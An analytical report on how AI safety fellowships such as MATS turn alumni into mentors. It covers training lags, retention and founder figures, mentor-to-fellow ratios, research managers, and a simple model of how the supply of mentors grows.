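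Biomedical scientists then wait roughly another decade for their first major grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research. This is usually an R01, which funds a project that the scientist leads. The average first-time recipient is now in their early forties, up from the mid-thirties around 1980.

Training can't explain most of that increase, because the time needed to earn a doctorate has changed far less over the same period. Longer postdoctoral posts, scarce permanent jobs and competition for grants are more likely causes. Some of the extra postdoctoral time is training, since scientists in many fields have more to learn than they did in 1980. Roughly, the doctorate and the first two or three years after it are mostly training, which adds up to nine or ten years at most. Much of the remaining wait is due to a shortage of money and posts.

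An R01 is also a late marker of the ability to mentor. New professors supervise doctoral students before they win one, using their university's start-up funds. Postdoctoral researchers and senior doctoral students often guide newer students without any formal title. The doctorate is therefore a better comparison for a first mentoring role, and winning an R01 is closer to founding a research group.

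Nanda, who has no PhD, thinks a doctorate is a great environment for learning to set a research agenda. The skill is harder to learn at companies, which often set agendas from the top. But he considers the four to six years a doctorate takes an immense drawback, thinks the quality of the supervisor matters more than the type of institution, and advises students to consider leaving whenever something better comes up. Some people will be ready to guide others before they finish a doctorate.

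AI safety trainees also face queues for jobs. In the MATS alumni survey, 32 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills as a benefit of the programme, 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. If alumni are right, a fellowship shortens the lag partly by helping capable people get noticed. Better teaching wouldn't do much for someone who is already capable and waiting for a job.

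### A range for the training lag

How long a trainee needs depends on what counts as mentoring. Someone who co-mentors a stream or guides a part-time project can rely on a senior researcher's judgement, but the main mentor on a full-time fellowship project has to decide whether the research question is worth asking and when to give up on it.

| Starting point | Co-mentoring or part-time mentoring | Main mentor of a full-time fellow |
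|---|---|---|
| Newcomer to research | 9 months to 2 years | 2 to 4 years |
| Doctorate or industry research experience | 6 months to 18 months | 1 to 2.5 years |

These ranges are estimates from limited evidence, and they apply only to fellows who eventually mentor. For newcomers, the lower end of the first column is a three-month fellowship plus a six-month extension. Two years is a reasonable minimum for the larger role because it gives a newcomer time to finish the extension, spend about a year in a job, and see several research ideas succeed or fail. Most of the careers in the table fit between one and three years. The upper limit of four years allows for slower people whom the table can't yet include, but nobody has measured it directly.

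The range for experienced researchers is based on even fewer cases. Hobbhahn is the only person in the table whose biography mentions a doctorate, and he probably began mentoring at MATS one and a half to two and a half years after starting his fellowship. The lower limit of one year assumes that someone who can already run research projects mainly has to learn the field. Nanda's warning about old habits is a reason not to set the limit lower, though someone who has supervised people for years and joins an established stream might be ready sooner.

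Cloud reached a co-mentoring role in about six months, so a few people will match or beat the fastest times here. Others will take far longer, and a newcomer who leaves a fellowship for a PhD may not become the main mentor of a full-time fellow for six years or more.

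## How many alumni become mentors or team leads

Alex Cloud's career shows how fast a fellow can become a mentor, but not how many fellows do. Measuring this would require following whole cohorts for years and recording who stayed in the field, who found a research job, who led a project or organisation, and who later supervised others. No fellowship appears to have published such a record. MATS has published figures for some of these steps, but not for mentoring.

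| Step | Best available figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Still working in the field | 75% of pre-2026 MATS alumni | MATS does not explain which jobs it counts |
| Employed in research | 49% of respondents to MATS's 2024 survey | Includes interns, and fewer than half of alumni replied |
| Leading a research project | None | |
| Founding an organisation | About 10% of MATS alumni | Some founders may have no staff |
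| Leading a team at an existing organisation | None | |
| Mentoring fellows | No published figure, but at least six MATS alumni | Covers only people who are easy to find |

These percentages describe different groups at different dates, so multiplying them together makes no sense. Alumni also take the steps in different orders. Marius Hobbhahn was running an organisation before he mentored at MATS, and someone with no job can mentor a part-time project.

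### Staying in the field

In MATS's 2024 survey, about 56 of the 72 respondents (78%) were still in the field, with 49% in jobs or internships and 29% researching without an employer. The response rate was 46%, so about 85 alumni didn't reply. The true share could range from 36%, if all of them had left the field, to 90%, if all had stayed. Both extremes are unlikely, but people with good news are usually more willing to reply, so the true share was probably somewhat below 78%.

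MATS has since published more prominent figures for the share of its alumni working on AI safety or security. In 2025, it reported 80% for pre-2025 alumni. MATS (2026), a January guide for applicants, gave about 80% for alumni in general, and by autumn 2026 the MATS website gave 75% for everyone who had finished before 2026. MATS presents the two later figures without explaining how it traced people or what work it counted as AI safety or security.

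The 80% and 75% figures cover different groups of alumni, so the drop doesn't by itself show that people left the field. Suppose MATS had 300 alumni by the end of 2024 and gained another 150 in 2025. If 80% of the older group were still in the field, that would be 240 people. The overall share would then be 75% if about 98 of the 150 newer alumni, or 65%, were also in the field. In that case, the share would have fallen because more of the newer alumni were looking for work or finishing a degree, not because anyone in the older group had left.

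A total of 75% could also be consistent with a larger fall. If 70% of the older group and 85% of the newer one remained, the total would still be about 75%. To measure a decline, MATS would have to check on the same people twice. It also changed its wording from "AI safety/security" to "AI alignment, transparency, and security", which might change whether some people working on policy are counted.

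Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the widest dataset, covering 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI, an AI governance programme. Clay estimated that around 80% of the 647 were working in AI safety, mostly at non-profits.

That 80% is weak evidence. Clay used AI tools to extract the data, then used his own judgment to decide whether each person worked in AI safety. He told a reader that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He describes the result as a rough indication rather than a conclusion.

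His sample probably also overrepresents people who stayed in the field, because he could find only those who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have moved to unrelated jobs have less reason to mention it. Clay also included current participants, but this matters less. If they made up a tenth of the profiles and he counted them all as working in the field, excluding them would lower his estimate only to about 78%.

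Clay defended his estimate by noting that MATS had found a similar share. But MATS fellows make up a third of his sample, so the two estimates partly cover the same people. Clay also agreed that it would be surprising if the other fellowships kept as many people in the field as MATS does.

Clay's data on repeat fellowships are more reliable, since they depend on what people listed rather than on his judgment of their jobs. After their fellowship, 72 people (11%) did another one. The share was 20% at ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, and 7% at MATS. So some of the alumni who are "still in the field" are still trainees. Clay thought repeat fellowships looked inefficient, but one reader saw no problem, arguing that some people need three months of funding and mentorship to change careers and others need six.

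Repeat fellowships also make it risky to add up results across programmes. Clay's totals for the nine fellowships come to 665, 18 more than the number of people in his dataset, presumably because some people attended two of the nine. If one of them became a mentor, both programmes could count that person.

Shorter programmes for beginners have very different results. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into project teams under a research mentor for a few weeks. In January 2024, Holton and Yagudin estimated in Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. The camp's organisers commissioned the report, and Arb's directors are alumni of the camp, but Holton investigated independently.

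The gap between the camp's 5–10% and MATS's 80% is a poor measure of the programs' relative quality, because the camp takes people at an earlier stage, whereas many MATS fellows have already decided to enter the field. Holton and Yagudin were also trying to estimate how many researchers the camp had produced who would otherwise have done something else, while MATS's 80% includes alumni who would have entered the field anyway.

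### Jobs, new organisations and teams

The 2024 survey remains the best source on how many MATS alumni have jobs, and a later figure roughly agrees with it. In 2025, MATS counted more than 200 alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. That was roughly 44% of the people it had trained, a little over 450 including those who had only just finished. Some of the 200 may work in policy or operations, so the share in research jobs could be lower.

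Anthropic hires directly from its fellowship, which has had more than 200 participants since early 2025. It reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on safety, and that many more went to other organisations. In a job advertisement, Anthropic says that over 40% of fellows received a full-time offer. The two figures may cover different cohorts, so the gap between them doesn't show how many fellows turned Anthropic down. Anthropic gives no figure for fellows who later became mentors, and even its earliest fellows finished quite recently.

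MATS also reports that about 10% of its alumni are founders, which would be about 45 of the 446 fellows trained before summer 2026. But MATS has described this group in different ways. In 2025 it counted pre-2025 alumni who had co-founded "active AI safety/security start-ups". In January 2026 it counted more than 30 alumni who had co-founded AI safety organisations or research teams. A new team inside a university would fit the 2026 description but not the 2025 one.

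The supply of supervisors depends more on the size of these organisations than on the number of founders. Two founders with no staff supervise nobody, but an organisation that grows to 30 people needs several team leads, who may not be founders. MATS names some of the organisations, including Apollo Research and Timaeus, but doesn't report how many people the founders supervise.

Team leads at existing organisations are even harder to count, partly because job titles don't always show who leads a team. MATS's *Anthropic*, which describes a stream of projects run by the company's researchers, has biographies of 11 mentors. Nine have the title "Member of Technical Staff", and a dataset built from LinkedIn titles would miss the five of them who lead a team or research group.

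The remaining evidence is individual cases, such as Joseph Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute. Lisa Thiergart, one of Alex Turner's former fellows, was a research lead and is now a senior director at the SL5 Task Force, which works on protecting advanced AI systems from theft. Turner describes the next jobs of four former fellows, including Thiergart. Cloud became his co-mentor, and the other two accepted jobs at Anthropic and Redwood Research. Two of the four therefore became mentors or leads, but they are unlikely to be typical because Turner chose them for a page that invites people to apply to his stream.

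### Counting the mentors

MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and the Anthropic Fellows Program do not appear to publish how many of their alumni have become mentors. SPAR has invited former fellows to apply as mentors, and Kidd says, without giving a number, that many MATS alumni have mentored at SPAR or AI Safety Camp.

The MATS mentor directory doesn't identify alumni, so it doesn't show how many MATS fellows have become MATS mentors. The entry *Jake Mendel*, for example, gives his employer and role but has no field for whether he was a fellow. None of the 11 biographies in the Anthropic stream mentions a past MATS fellowship, and neither do ten that MATS published for its autumn 2026 programme.

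Those 21 biographies don't show that alumni rarely mentor. Most of the ten autumn mentors work on biosecurity, and MATS launched its biosecurity track that autumn, so the track had no alumni to draw on. Biographies can also omit mentoring. The MATS home page profiled 13 successful alumni in 2026, and only two profiles, Bloom's and Nina Panickssery's, mention mentoring. At least three of the other alumni, Hobbhahn, Jesse Hoogland and Thomas Larsen, have mentored at MATS.

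At least six MATS alumni have become fellowship mentors: Cloud, Hobbhahn, Hoogland, Larsen and Panickssery at MATS, and Bloom at LASR. This count includes a person only if MATS or their former MATS mentor identifies them as a fellow, and if a mentor list, a biography or that former mentor shows that they later mentored in a fellowship.

Five out of 446 is 1.1%, and six is 1.3%. The true share is almost certainly higher, because the rule counts only people whom MATS or Turner had a reason to publicise. It would miss someone who supervised three SPAR projects without publicity.

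The number of alumni is also a little uncertain. Besides the figure of 446 fellows, MATS gave "over 500 researchers" in its January 2026 guide and 527 later that year. It may count some people as researchers but not as fellows. Using 527 would lower the minimum share mentoring at MATS from 1.1% to 0.9%.

MATS could replace this minimum with an actual count. Its website lists alumni on one page and past mentors on another, and its staff could compare the two lists in an afternoon. Counting alumni who mentor elsewhere would take longer, but one question in the next alumni survey would cover most of them.

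### Mentors who are alumni, and alumni who mentor

Matching the names gives two fractions that are easy to confuse. The share of mentors who are alumni measures how far a programme relies on people it trained itself. The share of alumni who mentor, or conversion share, matters more for whether fellowships can produce enough mentors.

The two fractions have the same numerator but different denominators. MATS planned to have 100 mentors for summer 2026, and the table shows what each fraction would be for different numbers of alumni among them. The numbers in the left-hand column are examples, because nobody has published the real one.

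| Alumni among 100 mentors | Share of mentors who are alumni | Share of 446 alumni who are mentoring |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 20% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 50% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 100% | 22.4% |

If half of its mentors were alumni, MATS could fairly claim to be training its own mentors, but only about one alumnus in nine would be mentoring there. The share of alumni who mentor at MATS equals the share of mentors who are alumni times the ratio of mentors to alumni, which is 100/446, or about 0.22.

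MATS had 100 places for mentors, so at most 22% of the alumni in the last row could mentor there at once, however good they were. If only a small share of alumni appear on one summer's list, that may be partly because there are so few places. More could take part over several years, since the list changes between cohorts, and others could mentor elsewhere.

Growth also lowers the share of alumni who have become mentors, because more of them finished recently. Suppose that in two programmes exactly 10% of fellows become mentors, always three years after they finish. One programme trains 100 people a year. After six years it has 600 alumni, and the 300 from its first three years have produced 30 mentors, or 5% of all alumni. The other starts with 10 people and doubles in size each year. After six years it has 630 alumni, but only 70 of them finished at least three years ago, and they have produced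 seven mentors, or 1.1% of all alumni. The growing programme's share is less than a quarter of the other's, even though its fellows are equally likely to become mentors.

MATS is much more like the growing programme. The 120 fellows planned for summer 2026 would alone raise the number of alumni from 446 to 566. If 20 alumni were mentoring, their share would fall from 4.5% to 3.5% even if none of them stopped. In autumn 2026, MATS also moved from two cohorts a year to three, which will add recent graduates even faster.

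A fairer measure would leave out alumni who have had little time to become mentors. The 2024 survey allows a rough estimate. If its 72 respondents were 46% of the eligible alumni from the first four programmes, there were about 157 such alumni, all of whom have now had at least three years. Four of the five known MATS mentors come from those programmes, while the fifth, Cloud, was a fellow later. That gives a minimum of 2.5%, more than twice the minimum for all alumni.

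The real share for those early cohorts is probably between 5% and 15%, if mentoring means taking responsibility for a fellow's project at any of the main fellowships. This is a guess, and nothing published rules out 3% or 20%. The lower end allows for a few mentors whom the strict rule misses, which seems the least to expect given Kidd's remark about SPAR and AI Safety Camp. The upper end is higher than the share of alumni who have founded something, and Kidd doesn't expect most fellows to become mentors as the best ones do.

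The share who supervise employed staff could be just as large, and could include many of the same people. Later cohorts may do worse than the early ones because they have entered a more crowded field, or better because MATS now has far more applicants to choose from and gives many fellows a longer extension.

### Why capable alumni may not mentor

No published survey appears to have asked alumni why they don't mentor. Some probably want to but can't find a place, since MATS has turned away many mentor applicants whom Kidd considered good enough. MATS asks these applicants about their mentoring and research experience, so an alumnus who has never supervised anyone is probably at a disadvantage to a professor or an established team lead. SPAR is an easier place to start mentoring.

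Others may decide that mentoring isn't worth the time. SPAR mentors can commit between 2 and 10 hours a week for three months, and in return they get help with their own projects. This is a good arrangement for someone with more ideas than they can pursue, but less attractive to a junior employee whose manager chooses the projects.

Status may push people the same way. Employers and grantmakers can see who wrote a paper, but good mentoring is much harder to demonstrate, and the fellow usually gets most of the credit for the result. The programmes also advertise research output. MATS's website gives its fellows' paper count (more than 215), their citation count (more than 17,000) and the share of alumni still in the field, but not the number of alumni who have trained someone else. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship.

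Large AI companies also pay well for individual research, so their researchers don't have to become managers to earn a good salary. If mentoring outsiders doesn't improve their pay or career prospects, they have to do it in their free time. Heavy workloads leave them less of that time, and researchers on confidential projects have fewer ideas they can share with a fellow who hopes to publish.

People can still mentor while working at an AI company. Of the 11 Anthropic mentors at MATS, five have biographies that mention no leadership role, so they appear to combine mentoring with their own research. Anthropic makes mentoring easier by sharing applications and infrastructure among its mentors and letting them supervise projects together. Alumni who join a company with a similar system may find it easier to start mentoring than those who work alone on a grant.

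Alumni who found organisations have little time for fellows in the first year or two, because they have to raise money, hire people and set up the organisation. But their organisations may later employ and train more people than the founders could have mentored through a fellowship. If only fellowship mentors were counted, such a founder would be counted as a loss, even though they had reduced employers' shortage of supervisors.

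According to MATS's figures, 20% to 25% of alumni are outside the field at any given time, though some may be finishing degrees or gaining experience they will bring back. Clay estimated that about 30 people in his dataset, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies but not on safety teams. Even if they become excellent managers, they won't supervise anyone in AI safety unless they return to the field or mentor in their spare time.

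Each explanation has a different remedy. More places for first-time mentors would help alumni who are already willing to mentor, and could do so within a single cohort. Alumni who prefer their own research would need a better reason to mentor, such as time set aside by their employer and credit toward promotion.

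## How many people one mentor can supervise, and who else can help

If few alumni become mentors, the field could still train enough people by having each mentor supervise many fellows. MATS has instead moved toward fewer fellows per mentor. Its first full-scale programme, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, or 4.4 fellows per mentor. It planned for 1.2 fellows per mentor in summer 2026.

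The figures in between come from MATS's *Winter 2023*, *Summer 2023*, *Winter 2024* and *Summer 2025*, and from a fellow's profile, *Guang-Yuan Hao*, which also describes the summer 2024 cohort. MATS's *Winter 2026* contains no numbers.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
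| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 40 | About 2.3 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 80 planned | No official figure | |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Winter 2026 | No figure | No figure | |
| Summer 2026 | 120 planned | 100 planned | 1.2 |

Some of these counts are imprecise. The 15 mentors counted for summer 2023 include one who found no applicant good enough and took nobody, according to Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who reviewed that cohort for MATS. For winter 2023–24, MATS gave a total of 20 mentors but named 23. Using 23 would lower the ratio from 3.2 to 2.7.

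### Why the ratio fell

The published hours don't show whether mentors have less time than they used to. MATS, then called SERI MATS, told applicants in its announcement *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort* to expect one or two hours a week with their mentor. It now promises at least one, but a minimum is hard to compare with a typical range. When MATS surveyed the winter 2023–24 fellows, they reported a median of two hours of contact a week and an average of three, but MATS doesn't appear to have published a similar survey since.

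Mentors also offer to take more fellows than they get. The 87 people who applied to mentor in winter 2024–25 expected to take 2.6 fellows each on average, more than twice the number per mentor planned for summer 2026. The applicants MATS accepts may be busier than those it rejects, but they would have to be much busier to explain the whole gap.

Shared mentoring and a change in counting more likely explain the decline, at least the recent part of it. In its figures for winter 2024–25, MATS counted two people who mentored the same fellows as one mentor. Counted that way, the typical fellow shared a mentor with two others, up from one in summer 2024. So individual streams were getting larger at about the time the number of fellows per named mentor was falling.

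Kidd's figures for the summer programme also fit this explanation. If MATS turned down about 80% of its 275 mentor applicants, it accepted about 55. He must have meant summer 2026, since only 115 people applied to mentor in summer 2025. But MATS planned to have 100 mentors that summer. The other 45 or so may be returning mentors who didn't have to apply, or colleagues who joined an accepted stream as co-mentors. If each of the 120 fellows had two mentors, each of the 100 mentors would help supervise 2.4 fellows on average, about the same as in summer 2024.

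The earlier part of the fall, from about four fellows per mentor to just over two, probably reflects how MATS chose to allocate fellows. When money limited the number of places in 2023, MATS gave each place to the mentor for whom one more fellow would add the most. An experienced mentor might get four fellows before a new mentor got any, but a new mentor's first fellow could add more than an experienced mentor's eighth. Under this rule, the more good mentors MATS has to choose from, the fewer fellows each one gets on average.

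MATS certainly has more mentor applicants to choose from. For winter 2024–25 it had about 1.1 for every fellow it planned to admit, and for summer 2026 about 2.3. This is roughly what we should expect if the main shortage is of people to supervise staff after the fellowship. But the ratio can't confirm that, because it would look the same if the fellowship only lacked money for more places.

The 1.2 figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people a mentor can handle. Over several years, up to November 2024, MATS supported 344 fellows with 69 mentors, or five fellows for each mentor, because many mentors returned for more than one cohort. More recent totals are too vague for the same calculation. *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* gives 631 alumni and "100+ mentors", but MATS planned to have 100 mentors in summer 2026 alone.

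### Where a mentor's hours go

Mentors' work starts with choosing fellows. For winter 2023–24, 429 people applied to MATS, and most mentors set their own questions or tasks for applicants. Neel Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem and show him what they found. MATS paid an outside company to test programming ability but could afford to test only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to decide by hand who should take the test. In summer 2026 MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time, which should spare mentors some of this work.

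How many fellows a mentor can supervise during the programme depends largely on how the mentor arranges meetings. One theoretical stream in MATS's summer 2026 list offers each fellow a one-hour individual meeting every week, plus a two-hour group meeting. Supervising three fellows this way would take five hours a week, compared with three hours for one fellow. Arthur Conmy schedules one hour a week for his whole group and adds individual meetings when needed. Another mentor spends an hour a week going through each fellow's research log and encourages daily written updates.

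The table shows what a week might look like for a mentor with three fellows. The hours in the first two rows are based on the theoretical stream, and the rest are guesses.

| Part of the week | Hours | Who could share it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual meetings about results and next steps | 3 | A co-mentor who knows the project |
| Group meeting | 2 | Outside collaborators and other fellows |
| Messages and technical questions | 1 | Other fellows or recent alumni |
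| Reading drafts | 1 | A co-mentor, or a research manager for structure and deadlines |
| Deciding whether a project should change direction | 1 | Only someone with comparable research taste |

That comes to a full working day, a little more than the six hours three fellows would take at the median of two hours each. With eight fellows and the same meetings, the mentor would spend ten hours a week in meetings alone.

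Most of this time comes out of the mentor's own research. In winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors said one more fellow would slow down their own projects, while only 20% said it would take time from their other fellows. Fellows make up for some of the lost time by working on the mentor's ideas, though less than mentors hope. Far fewer mentors found that the programme had advanced their particular agenda than had expected it to, and MATS thought first-time mentors had expected too much from ten weeks.

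The last task in the table is judging each fellow at the end, both for the extension and for employers. It takes little time but is the hardest to share. A research manager can report that a fellow works hard and meets deadlines, but usually can't say whether the fellow's ideas are good.

### One mentor with many fellows, or many mentors together

Nanda had supervised about 60 fellows by early 2026, more than a tenth of everyone MATS had trained. If he took part in every cohort from winter 2022–23 onwards, he averaged eight or nine per cohort.

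In winter 2023–24 he began with a month of remote training for 30 people. He did research live in front of them, gave lectures and ran reading groups, so an hour of his time could teach all 30. They then worked in pairs on a two-week research sprint, and he chose ten to continue, based mainly on how they did in the sprint. The successful pairs carried on with their sprint projects, so he had about five projects to follow instead of ten. He had also already seen every fellow do research, which most mentors see only after the programme starts.

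The megastream, a large joint stream where dozens of researchers pitch projects, spreads the work out instead. Co-mentors come to a project's meetings as needed, and some are as involved as the primary mentor. Fellows on some projects meet every day without a mentor. A researcher with one good idea and a couple of free hours can take part, and a first-time mentor can learn from a more experienced one.

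Nanda's approach produces far more fellows per mentor, but few people could copy it because it requires a mentor who enjoys teaching, an employer who allows the time, and a kind of research where two weeks is enough to show something. The megastream is easier to expand, but it needs a larger number of senior people per fellow. MATS hasn't published results by stream, so outsiders can't tell whether fellows do better with one busy expert or with several people who each give a little time.

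Two or three full-time fellows at once is a reasonable estimate for a mentor with another job. That is how many mentors ask for, and supervising them takes about a day a week. Someone who arranges their work around mentoring might manage eight to ten.

Those numbers don't include fellows in the extension. MATS now runs three cohorts a year. If a mentor takes two new fellows in each and 75% of them stay for another six months, the mentor would be supervising between three and four fellows at any given time, on average: one or two in the main programme and two or three in the extension. If the extensions lasted a year, the total would be nearly six. Fellows in the extension need fewer meetings, but a mentor who returns for every cohort still supervises more people than the single-cohort figures show.

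### What fellows valued

Fellows generally like their mentors, rating them an average of 8.0 out of 10 in summer 2023 and 8.1 the following winter. Rocket and colleagues found that 61% of the summer cohort said at least half of the value of MATS came from their mentor. In the winter cohort, 38% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme.

Half of the winter respondents who didn't name mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme named their peers. That would be between a fifth and a third of all respondents, depending on how MATS treated the 15 people who named no part. Fellows share an office and often a house, so they can help each other at any hour, which almost no mentor can do.

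Mentors' contributions varied widely. One summer fellow attributed 90% of the value to their mentor, because talking through the research exposed small misconceptions. Another put the figure at 20% and said the mentor "mostly listened, and didn't intervene", though this mentor also reviewed the team's paper and introduced them to people in the field.

Several winter fellows wanted more time with their mentors. One, who worked remotely, did most of the project alone and towards the end met the mentor only once a week for 20 or 30 minutes. Another said the mentor's time was extremely valuable but there was too little of it. A third had a mentor who knew the project only in outline, but got enough guidance from another fellow and a research manager. These accounts are consistent with the 2024 alumni survey, in which the less valuable mentors tended to be short of time or experience.

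However, we can't tell from fellows' complaints how many hours are enough. In summer 2023, Rocket and colleagues found that mentors who spent more time with fellows were no more likely to get into the details of a project. They also found that fellows who gave their mentor more of the credit were more likely to have stopped worrying about their publication record by the end. Good mentors may help fellows publish, or fellows who publish may give their mentors more credit.

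### What happened to mathematicians' students

A fellow's rating at the end of a programme can't show whether they will go on to train anyone else. Nobody has followed AI safety fellows for long enough to find out, but *The role of mentorship in protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, Nature, 2010) studied this question in mathematicians.

They used the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whose doctorate, to study several thousand mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They counted how many doctoral students each one trained over a whole career. They then compared the real records with randomised versions that shuffled students among supervisors, to estimate how many students each person would have trained if their supervisor had made no difference.

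Doctoral students whose supervisors had very few students went on to train 37% more students of their own than expected. Among students of supervisors who had many, those from the first third of the supervisor's career trained 29% more than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer.

Supervisors who are young or have few students may give each student more attention. But the study didn't measure attention, and other explanations are possible. For example, ambitious students may seek out rising supervisors, while older, famous ones may attract students who want a famous supervisor's name on their CV.

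There are also good reasons to doubt that the result applies to fellowships. A fellowship lasts months rather than the years a doctorate takes. Mathematicians normally need a university post to supervise doctoral students, so the number of students partly measures who got a good job. The first third of a mathematician's career lasts a decade or more, and someone ten years into it knows far more than a MATS alumnus one year out. The result is also about the number of students over a lifetime, whereas a mentor's hours limit how many people they can supervise at one time.

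The study still counts slightly against one common assumption, that the most senior person available will be the best at producing future mentors.

### How much research managers can take over

MATS first offered fellows optional coaching, called Scholar Support. In autumn 2023 it tried something closer to management with the fellows of one mentor, Ethan Perez. A staff member met each fellow every week, asked about progress and obstacles, and sent Perez a report. Perez said the reports gave him almost all the value he got from his own individual check-ins, and MATS adopted the model for most streams that winter.

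Research managers can do some things that mentors can't or won't. Among fellows who used the coaching in summer 2023, 35% told Rocket and colleagues that their mentor could have provided little or none of its value, and only 15% said nearly all of it. More than half doubted that their mentor would have given them extra time if asked. Demand was uneven, with ten fellows accounting for half of the coaching hours.

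Research managers seem to save mentors very little time. In winter 2023–24, the median mentor estimated that research management had added four productive hours over the ten weeks, and the average estimate was about nine. At two hours a week, one fellow takes 20 hours of a mentor's time over the same period, so the median estimate is enough time for a fifth of another fellow. About 15 mentors answered, and they were guessing, but the true figure would have to be several times higher for research managers to make up for a shortage of mentors.

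MATS argued that research management would let mentors take more fellows once there was funding for more places. That was hard to test at the time because most mentors had fewer fellows than they had asked for. The main benefit may be that mentors hear about problems earlier. Several mentors said they had changed how they ran meetings or dealt with a fellow's doubts because of something their research manager told them.

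Reporting to the mentor also has a drawback, because fellows may hide their difficulties from someone who will decide whether to endorse them. For that reason, the original coaches did not tell mentors what they heard from fellows. MATS now passes information to mentors with the fellow's consent, so fellows can still keep quiet about the problems that worry them most.

Research managers are easier to find than mentors. MATS's online staff biographies include a former software engineer who had also been a productivity coach, and a data analyst who changed careers in 2025 after seven years with a baseball team. One manager can also look after more people than most mentors can. In the spring 2024 extension, MATS had two full-time research managers for about 20 fellows in London. But 40% of the mentors who worked with a manager that winter thought the manager could use more research experience,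 and the field is short of people who have it.

### Recent alumni as co-mentors

Alumni already do parts of a mentor's job. Ten of them graded the research plans of the winter 2023–24 fellows, and others led weekly discussions about AI safety strategy. MATS found the grades useful enough to consult when choosing fellows for the extension. The discussions went less well, and many fellows wanted stronger leadership from the people running them.

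Recent alumni are best suited to answering technical questions. Rocket and colleagues noted that in 2023 the coaches did not help with debugging or learning new software tools, and not all of the mentors did. Someone who struggled with the same tools a year earlier could do this well, and could also read first drafts and meet a fellow between sessions with the main mentor. Recent alumni usually lack a tested sense of which projects are worth doing, and a name that employers recognise on a reference.

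Some fellows move on to a full mentoring role quickly. MATS's pages *Jesse Hoogland* and *Asa Cooper Strickland* describe the two men as fellows from winter 2022–23, and both were new mentors in winter 2023–24, about a year later. An earlier list of that cohort's mentors omitted Hoogland, which made it seem that he took at least six months longer to become a mentor than he did. Including Strickland raises the number of alumni known to have mentored in a fellowship from six to at least seven.

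Mentoring also seems to prepare people to take on more fellows. The winter 2023–24 mentors, most of them new to MATS, thought the programme had improved their mentoring by 18% on average, though that figure is hard to interpret. One mentor planned to take two or three interns the next summer, instead of one or two, and thought MATS had brought that forward by three to six months. If others progress at a similar rate, a co-mentor who starts with one fellow could have a normal load within a year or two.

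### Experienced researchers from academia and industry

Professors and senior engineers can take over more of a mentor's work than research managers or recent alumni can, because they already know how to plan a project, review results, help with a paper and tell someone that an idea has failed. Many have done this for dozens of people. They are less able to judge which problems matter for AI safety, and they may not know the employers who could hire their fellows.

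How much this matters depends on the subject. In biosecurity, where MATS opened a track in autumn 2026, an outsider's expertise may be what a fellow needs. But in interpretability, Nanda expects even senior newcomers to have to relearn some of their research taste.

Universities can also supply mentors in groups. In winter 2023–24, several researchers from New York University's Alignment Research Group joined MATS together. Each led a project with a small team and commented on the others' projects. They already worked on alignment, so their success wouldn't show that a group from another field could do the same. Professors also tend to have students, and MATS gives less priority to mentors who already get junior researchers through a university.

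Few people with that much experience come in through fellowships. About 13% of the fellows in summer 2023 had finished a PhD, and about 10% the following winter, or six to eight people in each cohort. These fellows seem to need less help. One experienced researcher in the winter cohort said research management had been of little use because they could keep themselves on track.

No programme has published a comparison of fellows supervised by newly recruited senior mentors with fellows supervised by people who have worked in AI safety for years. The cheapest way to get one would be to pair each recruit, who would know how to supervise, with a recent alumnus of the same research area, who would know the field. The megastream already lets two people share a project this way.

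## A model of how fast alumni can add to the supply of mentors

The supply of mentors grows only if some fellows become mentors themselves. The speed of growth depends on how many do so, how long they take, how many fellows each mentor trains, and how long mentors keep mentoring. A simple model of population growth combines these four factors. The data are too thin for a forecast, but the model shows which factors matter most.

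### How the model works

If 100 mentors each take on two fellows a year, they train 200 a year. If 10% of this year's fellows become mentors after three years, they will add 20 mentors three years from now. Meanwhile, about 10 of the 100 mentors stop mentoring each year because they change jobs, take on other duties or lose interest.

In symbols, M(t) is the number of mentors at time t, k is the number of fellows each mentor trains per year, p is the conversion share, τ is the training lag in years, and μ is the share of mentors who stop each year. Then

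dM/dt = p·k·M(t − τ) − μ·M(t)

The left side is the yearly change in the number of mentors. On the right, p·k·M(t − τ) is the number of alumni who start mentoring now. This number depends on how many mentors there were τ years ago, because those mentors trained the alumni. The number of mentors who leave, μ·M(t), depends on how many there are today.

If the inputs stay constant for long enough, the number of mentors settles into growth at a steady rate r, so that M(t) rises in proportion to e^(rt). Putting this into the equation gives

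r + μ = p·k·e^(−rτ)

A spreadsheet can find r by trial and error. The time mentors take to double is then about 0.69 divided by r.

The reproduction number, the average number of new mentors that one mentor produces over a mentoring career, is p·k/μ. If 10% of mentors stop each year, the average mentoring career lasts ten years. A mentor who trains two fellows a year trains 20 in that time, and at a conversion share of 10%, two of them become mentors. The training lag doesn't appear in this formula, so if the reproduction number is below one, the number of mentors shrinks however quickly fellows learn.

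The values k = 2 and μ = 0.1 are assumptions. Two fellows a year is a modest load for a mentor with another job. The exit rate is a guess. It implies an average mentoring career of ten years, and no one can yet have mentored at MATS for that long because its first full-scale programme ran in 2022.

A new programme also takes time to reach the steady rate. With the same inputs, a programme that started with 100 mentors and no past fellows would fall to about 74 mentors before its first alumni were ready to mentor, and would take about six years to return to 100.

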